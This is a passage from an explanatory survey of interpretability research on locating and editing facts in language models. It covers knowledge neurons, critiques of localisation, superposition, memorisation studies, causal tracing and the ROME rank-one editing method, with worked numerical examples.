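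They also changed the starting point of the integral. A zero activation may still carry information, so they replaced one word of the prompt at a time with a mask or an end-of-text marker and used the resulting activations as the baseline. With this change, the derivation above shows that the exact score for a single neuron is the effect of setting it to its activation on the altered prompt, rather than to zero.

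To compare methods, Chen and colleagues divided the change in probability for the target fact by the change for an unrelated fact, once when suppressing the neurons and once when amplifying them, then added the two ratios. On mBERT in English, their method scored 4.035 and that of Dai and colleagues 3.944. In Chinese the gap was much larger, at 10.285 against 5.579. The English scores average about two per operation, so changing the neurons for one fact affected an unrelated fact roughly half as much as the target.

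The language-independent neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers. Chen and colleagues compared changing these neurons with changing the neurons they had found in the other language, and with changing each language's neurons in turn.

| Neurons changed | mBERT, English | mBERT, Chinese | mGPT, English | mGPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to both languages | 2.359 | 7.175 | 2.542 | 8.868 |
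| Found in the other language | 2.139 | 2.292 | 2.400 | 2.350 |
| Each language's neurons in turn | 3.800 | 4.092 | 4.285 | 3.654 |

In Chinese, the common neurons did best by a wide margin. In English, changing each language's neurons in turn worked better than changing the common neurons, which were only slightly ahead of those from the other language. The experiment supports some overlap between languages, but the English results are weaker evidence for a single store of facts that serves both. The "editing" consisted of suppressing or amplifying activations, which is easier than installing a new answer.

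Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons that behave like the duplicates in the invented example. Suppressing either neuron barely changed the probability of the correct answer, but suppressing both lowered it substantially. They called these degenerate knowledge neurons and also found them in English-only models, so the duplication isn't just a result of learning facts in several languages. A score based on ablating one neuron at a time would tend to miss such pairs.

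Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, extended the search to seven languages and to larger models, including Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Keeping only the neurons common to every language leaves fewer neurons as languages are added, so they gave each neuron a score that rises with its average attribution and falls when the attribution varies between rephrasings or languages.

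Cao and colleagues then erased facts by setting the outgoing weights of the selected neurons to zero. On Llama 3, their measure of whether the edit worked averaged 68.23% across the languages, against 40.85% for random neurons. But locality, which they define as the share of unrelated prompts on which the model gives the same answer as before, averaged only 10.12% on Llama 3 and between 7% and 10% on the other three models. Taken literally, these figures mean that about nine in ten unrelated answers changed. Locality was even lower for random neurons, which suggests that the edits did general damage to the models. The success scores are therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons held particular facts.

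### Behaviours other than facts

The score works for any output with a measurable probability, not only for facts. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same formula, again with 20 steps, to find the five neurons in an image classifier that are most important for each image.

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to truthfulness in six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, 790 questions written to be hard for models to answer truthfully. Each prompt offered a correct and an incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order. For every neuron, they subtracted the attribution score for the incorrect letter from the score for the correct letter. This filters out neurons that merely make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

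Dai and colleagues had looked for neurons that recur across different wordings of one fact, whereas Li and colleagues looked for neurons that stand out on at least 40% of a set of different questions. They selected candidates on half of the questions and tested those neurons statistically on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half would not count as confirmation.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, setting the 37 identified neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 62.15% to 43.31%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.10%. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it took zeroing 655 neurons to lower accuracy from 50.76% to 49.38%. Guessing would give 50%, so that model's accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

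Li and colleagues tuned the threshold for selecting neurons by hand for each model, partly based on how much damage suppression did, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Suppressing the neurons also lowered scores on two other question sets, TriviaQA and MMLU, which they take as evidence of a general mechanism for truthfulness. But all three tests asked the model to choose among given answers, so the neurons may instead help it compare options or recall facts in general. Having the model write its own answers, and measuring honesty and knowledge separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

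## Do the located neurons hold the fact?

Dai and colleagues showed that a few neurons in BERT-base affect the probability the model assigns to "Dublin" as the capital of Ireland. Critics mostly accept the measurements but question whether they show that these neurons store the fact. The method used to find these neurons also finds neurons for grammar, and it can pick out different neurons when the prompt is reworded. It can also miss neurons that can substitute for one another, and a single neuron may be the wrong unit to look for.

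### Neurons for "this" and "these"

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn applied the search to the English agreement rule that requires "those horses" rather than "that horses". They used the 1,000 sentence pairs for this rule in BLiMP, a collection of pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. They hid the word before the noun and looked for neurons that raise the probability of the correct word.

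The search found two neurons in BERT-base. It identified neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most pairings with "this" or "that". It identified neither neuron for pairings of the opposite grammatical number. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search.

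To compare grammar with facts, the researchers measured how similar the attribution scores are from one prompt to the next. They treated the scores for each of n prompts as a vector, scaled it to length one, and put the vectors side by side in a matrix. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of that matrix, the similarity is

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

R² is 1 when every prompt gives the same pattern (σ₁² = n) and 0 when no two patterns overlap (σ₁² = 1). In BERT, R² was between 0.55 and 0.67 for the determiner tests, well inside the range for factual relations (0.21 to 0.87). By this measure, BERT localises "plural" about as well as it localises a typical fact. The grammar neurons were also in the top layers, where Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons.

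The parallel is weaker in GPT-2, where the determiner tests scored between 0.15 and 0.24 and the lowest-scoring factual relation scored 0.27. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the determiner tests scored between 0.24 and 0.48, again within the range for facts.

Editing the grammar neurons greatly changed BERT's probabilities but rarely changed which word it preferred. The probability of "this" roughly quadrupled, and the probability of "these" fell by more than half, but BERT still preferred the correct word in 94.8% of the pairs, down from 100%. On three related tests, with irregular nouns or an added adjective, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 points. The researchers point to a similar weakness with facts. In tests by Yao and others on two models and two datasets, the reliability of Dai and colleagues' editing method ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%.

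The two results for grammar are compatible. A fourfold rise for "this" and a fall of more than half for "these" change the ratio between them by a factor of about nine. If "these" starts out 50 times as probable as "this", it is still between five and six times as probable afterwards. The test therefore shows that the rest of the network also contributes to the answer, but these neurons can still have a large effect.

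It is less clear what the plural neuron represents. Suppressing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often before plurals. Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

A defender of knowledge neurons can accept all of this, since the attribution score was never limited to facts. The grammar results are evidence against a special store for facts, but they are consistent with the finding that certain neurons have an unusually large effect on certain answers.

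### Reversed relations and synonyms

Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn then asked whether a model edited with ROME behaves as if it had learned a new fact. ROME, described in the next section, rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested such edits on simple rephrasings, and the researchers added two harder tests.

One test reverses the relation. After an edit that changes Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, the researchers give the model "Rome is the capital of" and count a success if "Canada" is more probable than "Italy". The other test uses a related word. After an edit that changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should assign a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher" when it completes "Anaxagoras is a".

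| Model | Edited relation | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% (related word) |
| GPT-2 XL | capital of | 96.37% | 23.71% (reversed) |
| GPT-2 XL | capital | 99.79% | 25.17% (reversed) |
| Llama 2 | field of work | 100% | 58.36% (related word) |
| Llama 2 | capital of | 100% | 33.40% (reversed) |
| Llama 2 | capital | 100% | 33.64% (reversed) |

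Individual edits failed to carry over to similar sentences. After an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". An edit that made the model write "The authors near the taxi drivers is" had no effect on sentences about pilots.

Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow others, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. They argue that someone who believes Rome is Canada's capital must also accept that Canada's capital is Rome, so an edit to a model that does not carry over to the reversed sentence has changed only which words the model tends to produce.

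The related-word test is strong evidence for this, because "works in linguistics" and "is a linguist" mean nearly the same thing. The reversal test is harder to interpret. A model that still completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" fails the test, but it has also kept a true fact that was not part of the edit and that a locality test might well check. A model might also store the two directions of a relation separately, in which case editing one would not change the other, even if the edit was made exactly where the first was stored.

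Another possible reply is that ROME edits the wrong place. *Precise Localization of Memories*, a paper submitted anonymously for peer review, finds that locate-then-edit methods often respond to a change of subject but not to a change of relation. It attributes this to imprecise localisation and proposes editing single neurons. If that is right, failed edits are evidence against particular methods of finding facts, and the facts could still be stored in a specific place.

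### Different wordings, different neurons

If a few neurons store a fact, the search should find the same ones however the prompt expresses it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They found the knowledge neurons for each wording of a fact separately and computed a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

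Suppose three wordings of the fact about Dublin lead to the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {E, F}. The search has found six distinct neurons, but only A appears more than once, so the consistency is 1/6, or about 0.17. This measure is lenient. A stricter one that counted only neurons appearing for every wording would give this fact a score of zero.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. To check that the result did not depend on one search method, they used three: Dai and colleagues' method, a variant called sequential integrated gradients, and their own method from the multilingual study. With a fixed cut-off, all three methods classified the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. When an algorithm set the cut-off by splitting the scores into two groups, the shares were 53%, 70% and 70%.

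These percentages depend on the cut-off between consistent and inconsistent facts, but the scores are low on both sides of it. In Llama 3, using Dai and colleagues' search and the fixed cut-off, the inconsistent facts had an average consistency of 0.03 and the "consistent" ones only 0.16.

Chen and colleagues also erased facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table gives their results for Llama 3. Generality measures how well the edit works on other wordings, and locality measures how well it leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

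| Neurons erased | Type of fact | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Those for one wording | inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all wordings | consistent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Those for all wordings | inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording barely affected the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised generality to 0.40, but doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and changed many unrelated answers. Reliability never rose above 0.36, so all these edits were fairly weak.

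The researchers propose an alternative called query localisation, in which knowledge neurons belong to a particular wording (the query) rather than to the fact, and the attention blocks select which of them become active. To test this, they weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt. This substantially lowered the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons and the probability of the correct answer, but had little effect on other neurons, including those for other wordings.

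The attention experiment has a simpler possible explanation. Attention carries information about "Ireland" to the position where the model predicts the answer. Weakening attention reduces the input to later neurons, and the neurons most active on that prompt can lose the most activation. The result shows that knowledge neurons depend on attention, which few would dispute, but it is only indirect evidence that attention selects among several stored versions of a fact.

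The low consistency may also come partly from the search method. All three methods build on integrated gradients, so they share its weaknesses, and each applies a cut-off that can exclude neurons scoring only slightly too low. Chen and colleagues themselves provide some evidence that shared neurons exist. They scored neurons much as Cao and colleagues did, favouring those with high and steady attribution across wordings. Erasing the neurons selected this way raised generality for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 from 0.04 to 0.30, with a locality of 0.88 and a rise in perplexity of only 9%. Erasing any small set of neurons should not have worked this well if each wording had a completely separate set.

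### Neurons that cover for each other

Redundancy causes a different problem. In the earlier example of a duplicated neuron, each copy had a low score, and in the extreme case the score is zero. Suppose two neurons each have an activation between 0 and 1, and the probability of "Dublin" equals the larger activation. On the prompt about Ireland, both activations are 1.

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Probability of "Dublin" |
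|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, so the published formula gives each a score of 0, although the answer depends entirely on the pair.

The degenerate knowledge neurons described in the previous section behave much like this. To find them, Chen and colleagues began with the knowledge neurons they had already located for a fact. They kept those that barely lowered the probability of the answer when suppressed alone, then suppressed these in pairs and recorded each pair that caused a large drop.

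The search covers only pairs of neurons that already have high attribution scores, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Ten located neurons form 45 pairs, but the 36,864 neurons in BERT-base form about 679 million, and far more groups of three or more. If neurons are scored one at a time, the search can never include a perfectly redundant pair like the one in the example. The known cases of degeneracy may therefore be a small part of the total.

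Chen and colleagues distinguish degeneracy from plain duplication because each neuron in a pair may also contribute to other facts. Deleting one neuron could leave the fact about Ireland intact but damage another fact.

They also used these neurons to detect false statements, classifying a statement as true when the neurons' average activation passed a threshold. For an English BERT, 50.4% of the statements this method accepted were true, compared with 30.1% when the model judged the statements directly. But the method recognised only 57.1% of the true statements, compared with 98.3% for direct judgement. The researchers located the neurons using one set of facts and tested them on other facts with the same relation. Any success therefore shows that the neurons carry information about a relation such as "capital of", but is little evidence about whether they store a particular capital.

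Redundancy is compatible with neurons storing facts, since a model could store a fact twice. But it makes negative results unreliable, because a neuron may contribute to the answer even when ablating it does no harm. Anyone who wants to delete a fact also has to find every copy.

### Facts that spread over many neurons

A layer's activations form a vector, and each neuron is one coordinate of that vector. A fact could therefore correspond to a single direction in the activation space and still involve every neuron. The argument so far has depended on the assumption that if a fact has a compact location, that location consists of a few neurons.

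Take a layer of four neurons whose activations can be negative, as they can in gated layers. Let the fact about Dublin correspond to the activations

u₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)

Someone searching for individual neurons would find the fact spread evenly over the whole layer. But the fact lies along a single direction, u₁, so an experimenter who knew u₁ could measure the fact's strength with one number, the dot product h·u₁, which is 1 when the layer's activation vector h equals u₁.

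Superposition goes a step further, because the layer then represents more features than it has neurons. Three more directions of the same length are at right angles to u₁ and to each other:

u₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½)

u₃ = (½, −½, ½, −½)

u₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

Four further features can each correspond to a single neuron, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), so that the layer represents eight features with four neurons. The features then interfere with each other. When only u₁ is present, each single-neuron feature also appears to be present at half strength. Later weights can correct for this by filtering out anything at or below one half, which works as long as few features are active at once.

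The result of deleting the fact about Dublin now depends heavily on the coordinates used. Ablating one neuron reduces the fact's strength only from 1 to ¾. Ablating all four removes the fact and the other seven features. Using the projection formula from the probing experiments to subtract the u₁ direction removes the fact completely. This leaves u₂, u₃ and u₄ untouched and reduces each single-neuron feature only from 1 to ¾.

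If real models store facts this way, superposition could explain several of the results above. Knowledge neurons would then be the coordinates where a fact's direction has its largest components. They would measurably affect the answer, but they would also affect other facts, and erasing them would seldom be enough to remove the fact. A small change in wording could push different coordinates over the cut-off, even if the direction stayed almost the same.

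Experiments have to settle whether facts in language models have this form. Chen and colleagues cite 2023 work by the AI company Anthropic, which found that a neuron's activation can mean different things in different contexts and that researchers can break neurons down into features that are easier to interpret. They still defend studying neurons, on the grounds that the neuron is the most natural unit and makes results easier to check and apply. Neurons are part of the architecture, whereas experimenters need a further method to find directions, and that method can introduce its own errors. Researchers use parameter decomposition, covered in a later section, to look for better units in the weights themselves.

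### Planting something, then looking for it

The experiments above can't establish whether a search method found the right place, because nobody knows where a trained model's facts really are. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) address this problem in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* with their INJ benchmark (short for "injection"). They put a new piece of information into a small, chosen set of weights, then run a localisation method on the altered model and check whether it identifies those weights. Their published code covers GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

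When experimenters know which neurons store a sentence, they can measure how many of those neurons a method finds. Suppose they plant a sentence in the weights of 100 of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons, and a method returns 100 candidates. A random list would contain about 0.3 correct neurons on average. A list with 60 correct neurons would be far better than chance, and the experimenters would also know that the method had missed 40.

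A good result on INJ would not prove that the method works on ordinary knowledge, because the experimenters restrict the planted information to a few weights, whereas normal training can change every weight. A method that finds information stored in a few weights might fail when the information is spread across many.

Their other benchmark, DEL (for "deletion"), covers text that the model memorised during its original training. The location of this memory is unknown, so Chang and colleagues remove the neurons that a method identifies and measure how much of the memorised sequence the model loses. DEL complements INJ, in which the location is known but the memory is artificial.

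*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises the results of these benchmarks and singles out methods derived from network pruning, which looks for parts of a network that can be removed. Localisation could identify neurons that contribute to memorising a sequence, but removing those neurons often affected the model's memory of other sequences too. The neurons therefore had a causal effect, but it was not specific to one sequence. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would neurons that help the model recite text in general.

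### Where memorised text is

Memorised text is easier to test than facts, because a model either reproduces a passage word for word or does not. Researchers often call a passage memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, continues with exactly the next 32. Memorisation also matters in practice because the passage may contain private or copyrighted material.

However, a model can reproduce a passage exactly without recalling it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) separates passages that a model recalls because they occurred many times in its training data from those it can guess using its general command of language. A model that continues a familiar pattern, such as counting upwards, may never have needed to store the text. A significant share of the passages that models could reproduce were guesses. Searching for the neurons behind a guessed passage would lead to neurons that support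 general language skills, and removing them would damage those skills.

The researchers trained neural networks of a kind used for images to classify passages into the categories from the language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They then looked at which regions of those weights the classifiers relied on. As the researchers acknowledge, this localises memorisation only indirectly, because it shows where the categories look different, not which parameters produce the text. The study also leaves out feed-forward layers and covers only Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

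Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, instead studied which parameters change as a model memorises a passage. They used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, because the developers had published the training data and copies of the models saved during training. They compared 32 memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data with 32 memorised passages that occur at most five times, and with two control groups of 32 passages each that the models had not memorised.

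Their method divides up the loss, a number that falls as the model predicts a passage better. Suppose one training step subtracts uᵢ from parameter i. The passage's loss then changes by

change in loss = −(Φ₁u₁ + Φ₂u₂ + Φ₃u₃ + …)

where Φᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to parameter i, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The sum is exact for the same reason that the integrated-gradients score equals the effect of ablation. Because there is one term for each parameter, the researchers can add up the terms for a layer to see how much that layer contributed to learning or forgetting the passage.

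They also measured how closely the update from training on a passage matches the direction that lowers the loss on that passage, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average through most of training was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and about 0.18 for the controls. The difference was especially large in the lower layers. Updates from other training data tended to work against the frequently repeated passages, which may be why the model needed to see them so often.

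Eichin and colleagues then changed a small set of parameters that their analysis had identified as influential early in training. Most were in the lower attention and feed-forward layers, and changing them removed memorisation from the final model. This is stronger evidence than the layer totals alone, because a parameter that mattered early in training might have lost its role by the end.

The measurements are somewhat approximate because the saved models lack some of the information used in the original training. The researchers therefore simulated updates at selected points, leaving out one component and estimating another. They also could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised, which they attribute to small numerical differences between computers. Such differences can matter because the test requires 32 exact tokens, so a passage fails if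 even one token changes.

This study points to lower layers, whereas Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. The two results need not conflict, because Dai and colleagues measured activations only at the blank, near the end of the process of producing an answer, while Eichin and colleagues counted parameter changes that affect the processing of every token in a passage. The studies also examined different behaviours. Reciting a passage requires one exact sequence of words, but knowledge that Dublin is Ireland's capital should survive a change of wording.

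## How does causal tracing find a fact, and how is the fact rewritten?

Dai and colleagues looked for facts only at the blank, whereas Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every layer at every position in the sentence. In their method, causal tracing, they damaged the part of the input that names the subject, then repaired one internal state at a time to see which repairs restored the answer. The results led them to a range of feed-forward layers. They then used a second method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to rewrite the weights of one of these layers, and tested whether the model behaved as if it had learned a new fact.

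Most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, which they number from 0 to 47.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves the state (the residual-stream vector that leaves a layer) at every layer and token position.

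In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the correct completion is still a city, but the input no longer clearly identifies the landmark. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the model's token vectors and repeated each run with ten noise samples.

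The third run, corrupted with restoration, starts from the same noisy input. At one layer and one token, the experimenter replaces the corrupted state with the saved clean one and lets the model continue. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that state carried information important for the answer.

Two differences summarise the result, where P is the probability of the correct answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

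indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They counted a fact as known if the model's own continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word, so the average starting probability could be as low as 27%.

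### Where the effect peaks

The indirect effect was large in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring a single vector recovered almost half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix to the paper puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points.)

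The state at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so restoring it does not show what layer 15 itself does. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Restoring one block in one layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for feed-forward layers, in a window centred on layer 17, and 1.6 points for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Ten layers are about a fifth of the network, so these figures are evidence for the role of a broad band of feed-forward layers.

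In a further test, they restored a state at the last subject token but kept all the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such pattern. The test is better evidence for the role of feed-forward layers than the peak alone, because it shows that a clean early state helps only if the feed-forward layers after it can process it.

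Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

Some facts don't follow the average pattern. When the model named the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, the word "Windows" had the decisive effect. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric". The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame", and it may have been guessing from the French title.

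Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients, the method behind Dai and colleagues' scores, to the same sentences. The resulting maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle feed-forward layers. Researchers can therefore find different locations for the same facts in the same model, depending on the method they use.

### How much depends on the noise

Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise and also corrupted the token after the subject, with similar results. But when they reduced the noise to a third of its usual size, the total effect became too small for the method to be useful.

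Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted prompts by swapping the subject instead of adding noise. For example, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", then restored states from the original prompt. On 145 pairs of prompts, the clear feed-forward peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL largely disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

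They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing because it produces inputs unlike any in training. They found some evidence for this in a different task, where noise disturbed certain attention heads (separate units within an attention block) and swapping names did not. They do not conclude that the results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

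The two kinds of corruption also remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so swapping one for the other leaves that information in place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden, which cannot reveal components that respond to any political leader. Noise removes both the general and the specific information, so part of the peak may come from restoring the general information. The guide also notes that researchers had not used the noise method much recently, partly because slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer correctly.

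Zhang and Nanda found that the results also depend on whether layers are restored together and on how the effect is measured. In Meng and colleagues' setting, restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers in a window may work together, or the window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. With noise, the measure determined whether the last subject token or the middle subject tokens had the larger total effect. The last token's total was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured the gap between the pre-softmax scores of the correct answer and an alternative.

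A more recent method identifies the layers that the subject's representation has to pass through. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". They then sent those vectors through as few layers as possible. The skipped layers received vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so they could not pass on any information about Merkel.

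For most of the facts tested, the representation was complete by the early or middle layers, in agreement with causal tracing. But it usually had to pass through several layers first, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one other sufficient set of layers, which tended to be deeper in the network and to include more layers. A required layer doesn't necessarily contain the fact, since it may only convert the representation into a form that another layer can use. The results still count against the idea that a single layer retrieves each fact.

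### Other kinds of model

The early site appears in many models, though not all, and the relative roles of feed-forward and attention blocks vary. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the role of attention in the first layers was more visible. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early feed-forward site in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both the early and late sites in every text-only model it tested, but only the late one in models of the LLaVA type, which add image input to an existing language model.

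Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the hardest case to interpret. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models with 100 known facts. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had the large effects that Meng and colleagues had described. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects.

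However, holding attention at its corrupted values barely reduced the effect in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues concluded that this test does not suppress attention properly. They instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, which confirmed that early attention mattered.

Meng's group had seen the same combination of results in GPT-J and drawn the opposite conclusion. They suggested that early attention gathers the parts of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle", at its last token, and that the feed-forward layers then supply the facts. Zeroing early attention would damage recall even if the feed-forward layers store the facts, because the model could not assemble the name it needs to look up. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen models need early attention to recall facts, but not that attention stores them.

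### The output matrix as a memory

Causal tracing changes activations for a single run. To change a fact permanently, ROME rewrites the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. If W is this matrix and k is the list of the layer's neuron activations at one token, the layer's output is Wk plus small constant terms. In GPT-2 XL, k contains 6,400 numbers, the output contains 1,600, and W has about 10.2 million weights.

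Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from 1972. Such a memory is a matrix that returns a value v when multiplied by the matching key k. Here the key is the pattern of activation across the entire layer, whereas for Geva and colleagues it was one neuron's incoming weights. A fact therefore does not need its own neuron.

Suppose W already stores many pairs (kᵢ, vᵢ) as accurately as possible, in the sense that it minimises the sum of the squared errors |Wkᵢ − vᵢ|². To add a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME looks for the matrix W′ that minimises the same sum while returning exactly v\* for k\*. If K and V are matrices whose columns are the old keys and values, and C = KKᵀ, the solution follows in three steps:

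WC = VKᵀ (W minimises the error on the old pairs)

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ (W′ does the same, subject to W′k\* = v\*)

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ (subtracting the first line from the second)

The vector Λ comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which handles the constraint. Setting W′k\* equal to v\* determines its value and gives the full update:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change to W is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. A matrix of this form has rank one, which gives the method its name. The change can alter every weight in W, whereas Dai and colleagues changed the outgoing weights of only a few neurons.

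The keys that training stored in W are unknown, but the update depends on them only through C, which measures how strongly they point in each direction. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation patterns collected by running Wikipedia text through the model.

The same formula can also be derived more simply, by finding the change that makes the layer return v\* for k\* while altering its outputs for ordinary text as little as possible on average. This derivation works for any matrix, whether or not it stores facts, so the algebra is not evidence that a feed-forward layer works as a memory.

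### A small example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs. It initially copies its input, so W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], written row by row. The matrix C is [[1, 0], [0, 4]], which means ordinary text activates the second neuron more strongly than the first. The new key is k\* = (1, 1), and the layer should return v\* = (3, 1) for this key.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Current output, Wk\* | (1, 1) |
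| Missing part, v\* − Wk\* | (2, 0) |
| C⁻¹k\* | (1, 0.25) |
| k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* | 1.25 |
| Change to W | [[1.6, 0.4], [0, 0]] |
| New matrix, W′ | [[2.6, 0.4], [0, 1]] |

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives (2.6 + 0.4, 0 + 1) = (3, 1), as required. The edit also changes the outputs for other keys. The output for the rare direction (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (2.6, 0), a shift of 1.6, while the output for the common direction (0, 1) moves from (0, 1) to (0.4, 1), a shift of 0.4.

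A simpler update that ignores C would shift both outputs by 1. If we weight each squared shift by how much ordinary text uses that direction, the total is 1.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 4 = 3.2 for ROME and 1² × 1 + 1² × 4 = 5 for the simpler update.

Every other key k shifts along the same line, by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction measures how much k overlaps with k\*. It is 1 for k\* itself and 0 for a key such as (1, −4), whose output doesn't change. Rephrasings of a fact should produce keys close to k\*, which lets the edit carry over to them. A similar subject may also have an overlapping key, so the edit can change answers about that subject by mistake.

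### Choosing the key and the value

To change the model's stored location for the Space Needle, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to the new answer.

To compute the key, Meng and colleagues ran the model on short texts ending in the subject's name and recorded the neuron activations at the name's last token in layer 18. They averaged the activations over 20 random openings so that the key would not depend on a particular context. Without the openings, ROME's overall score on their main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

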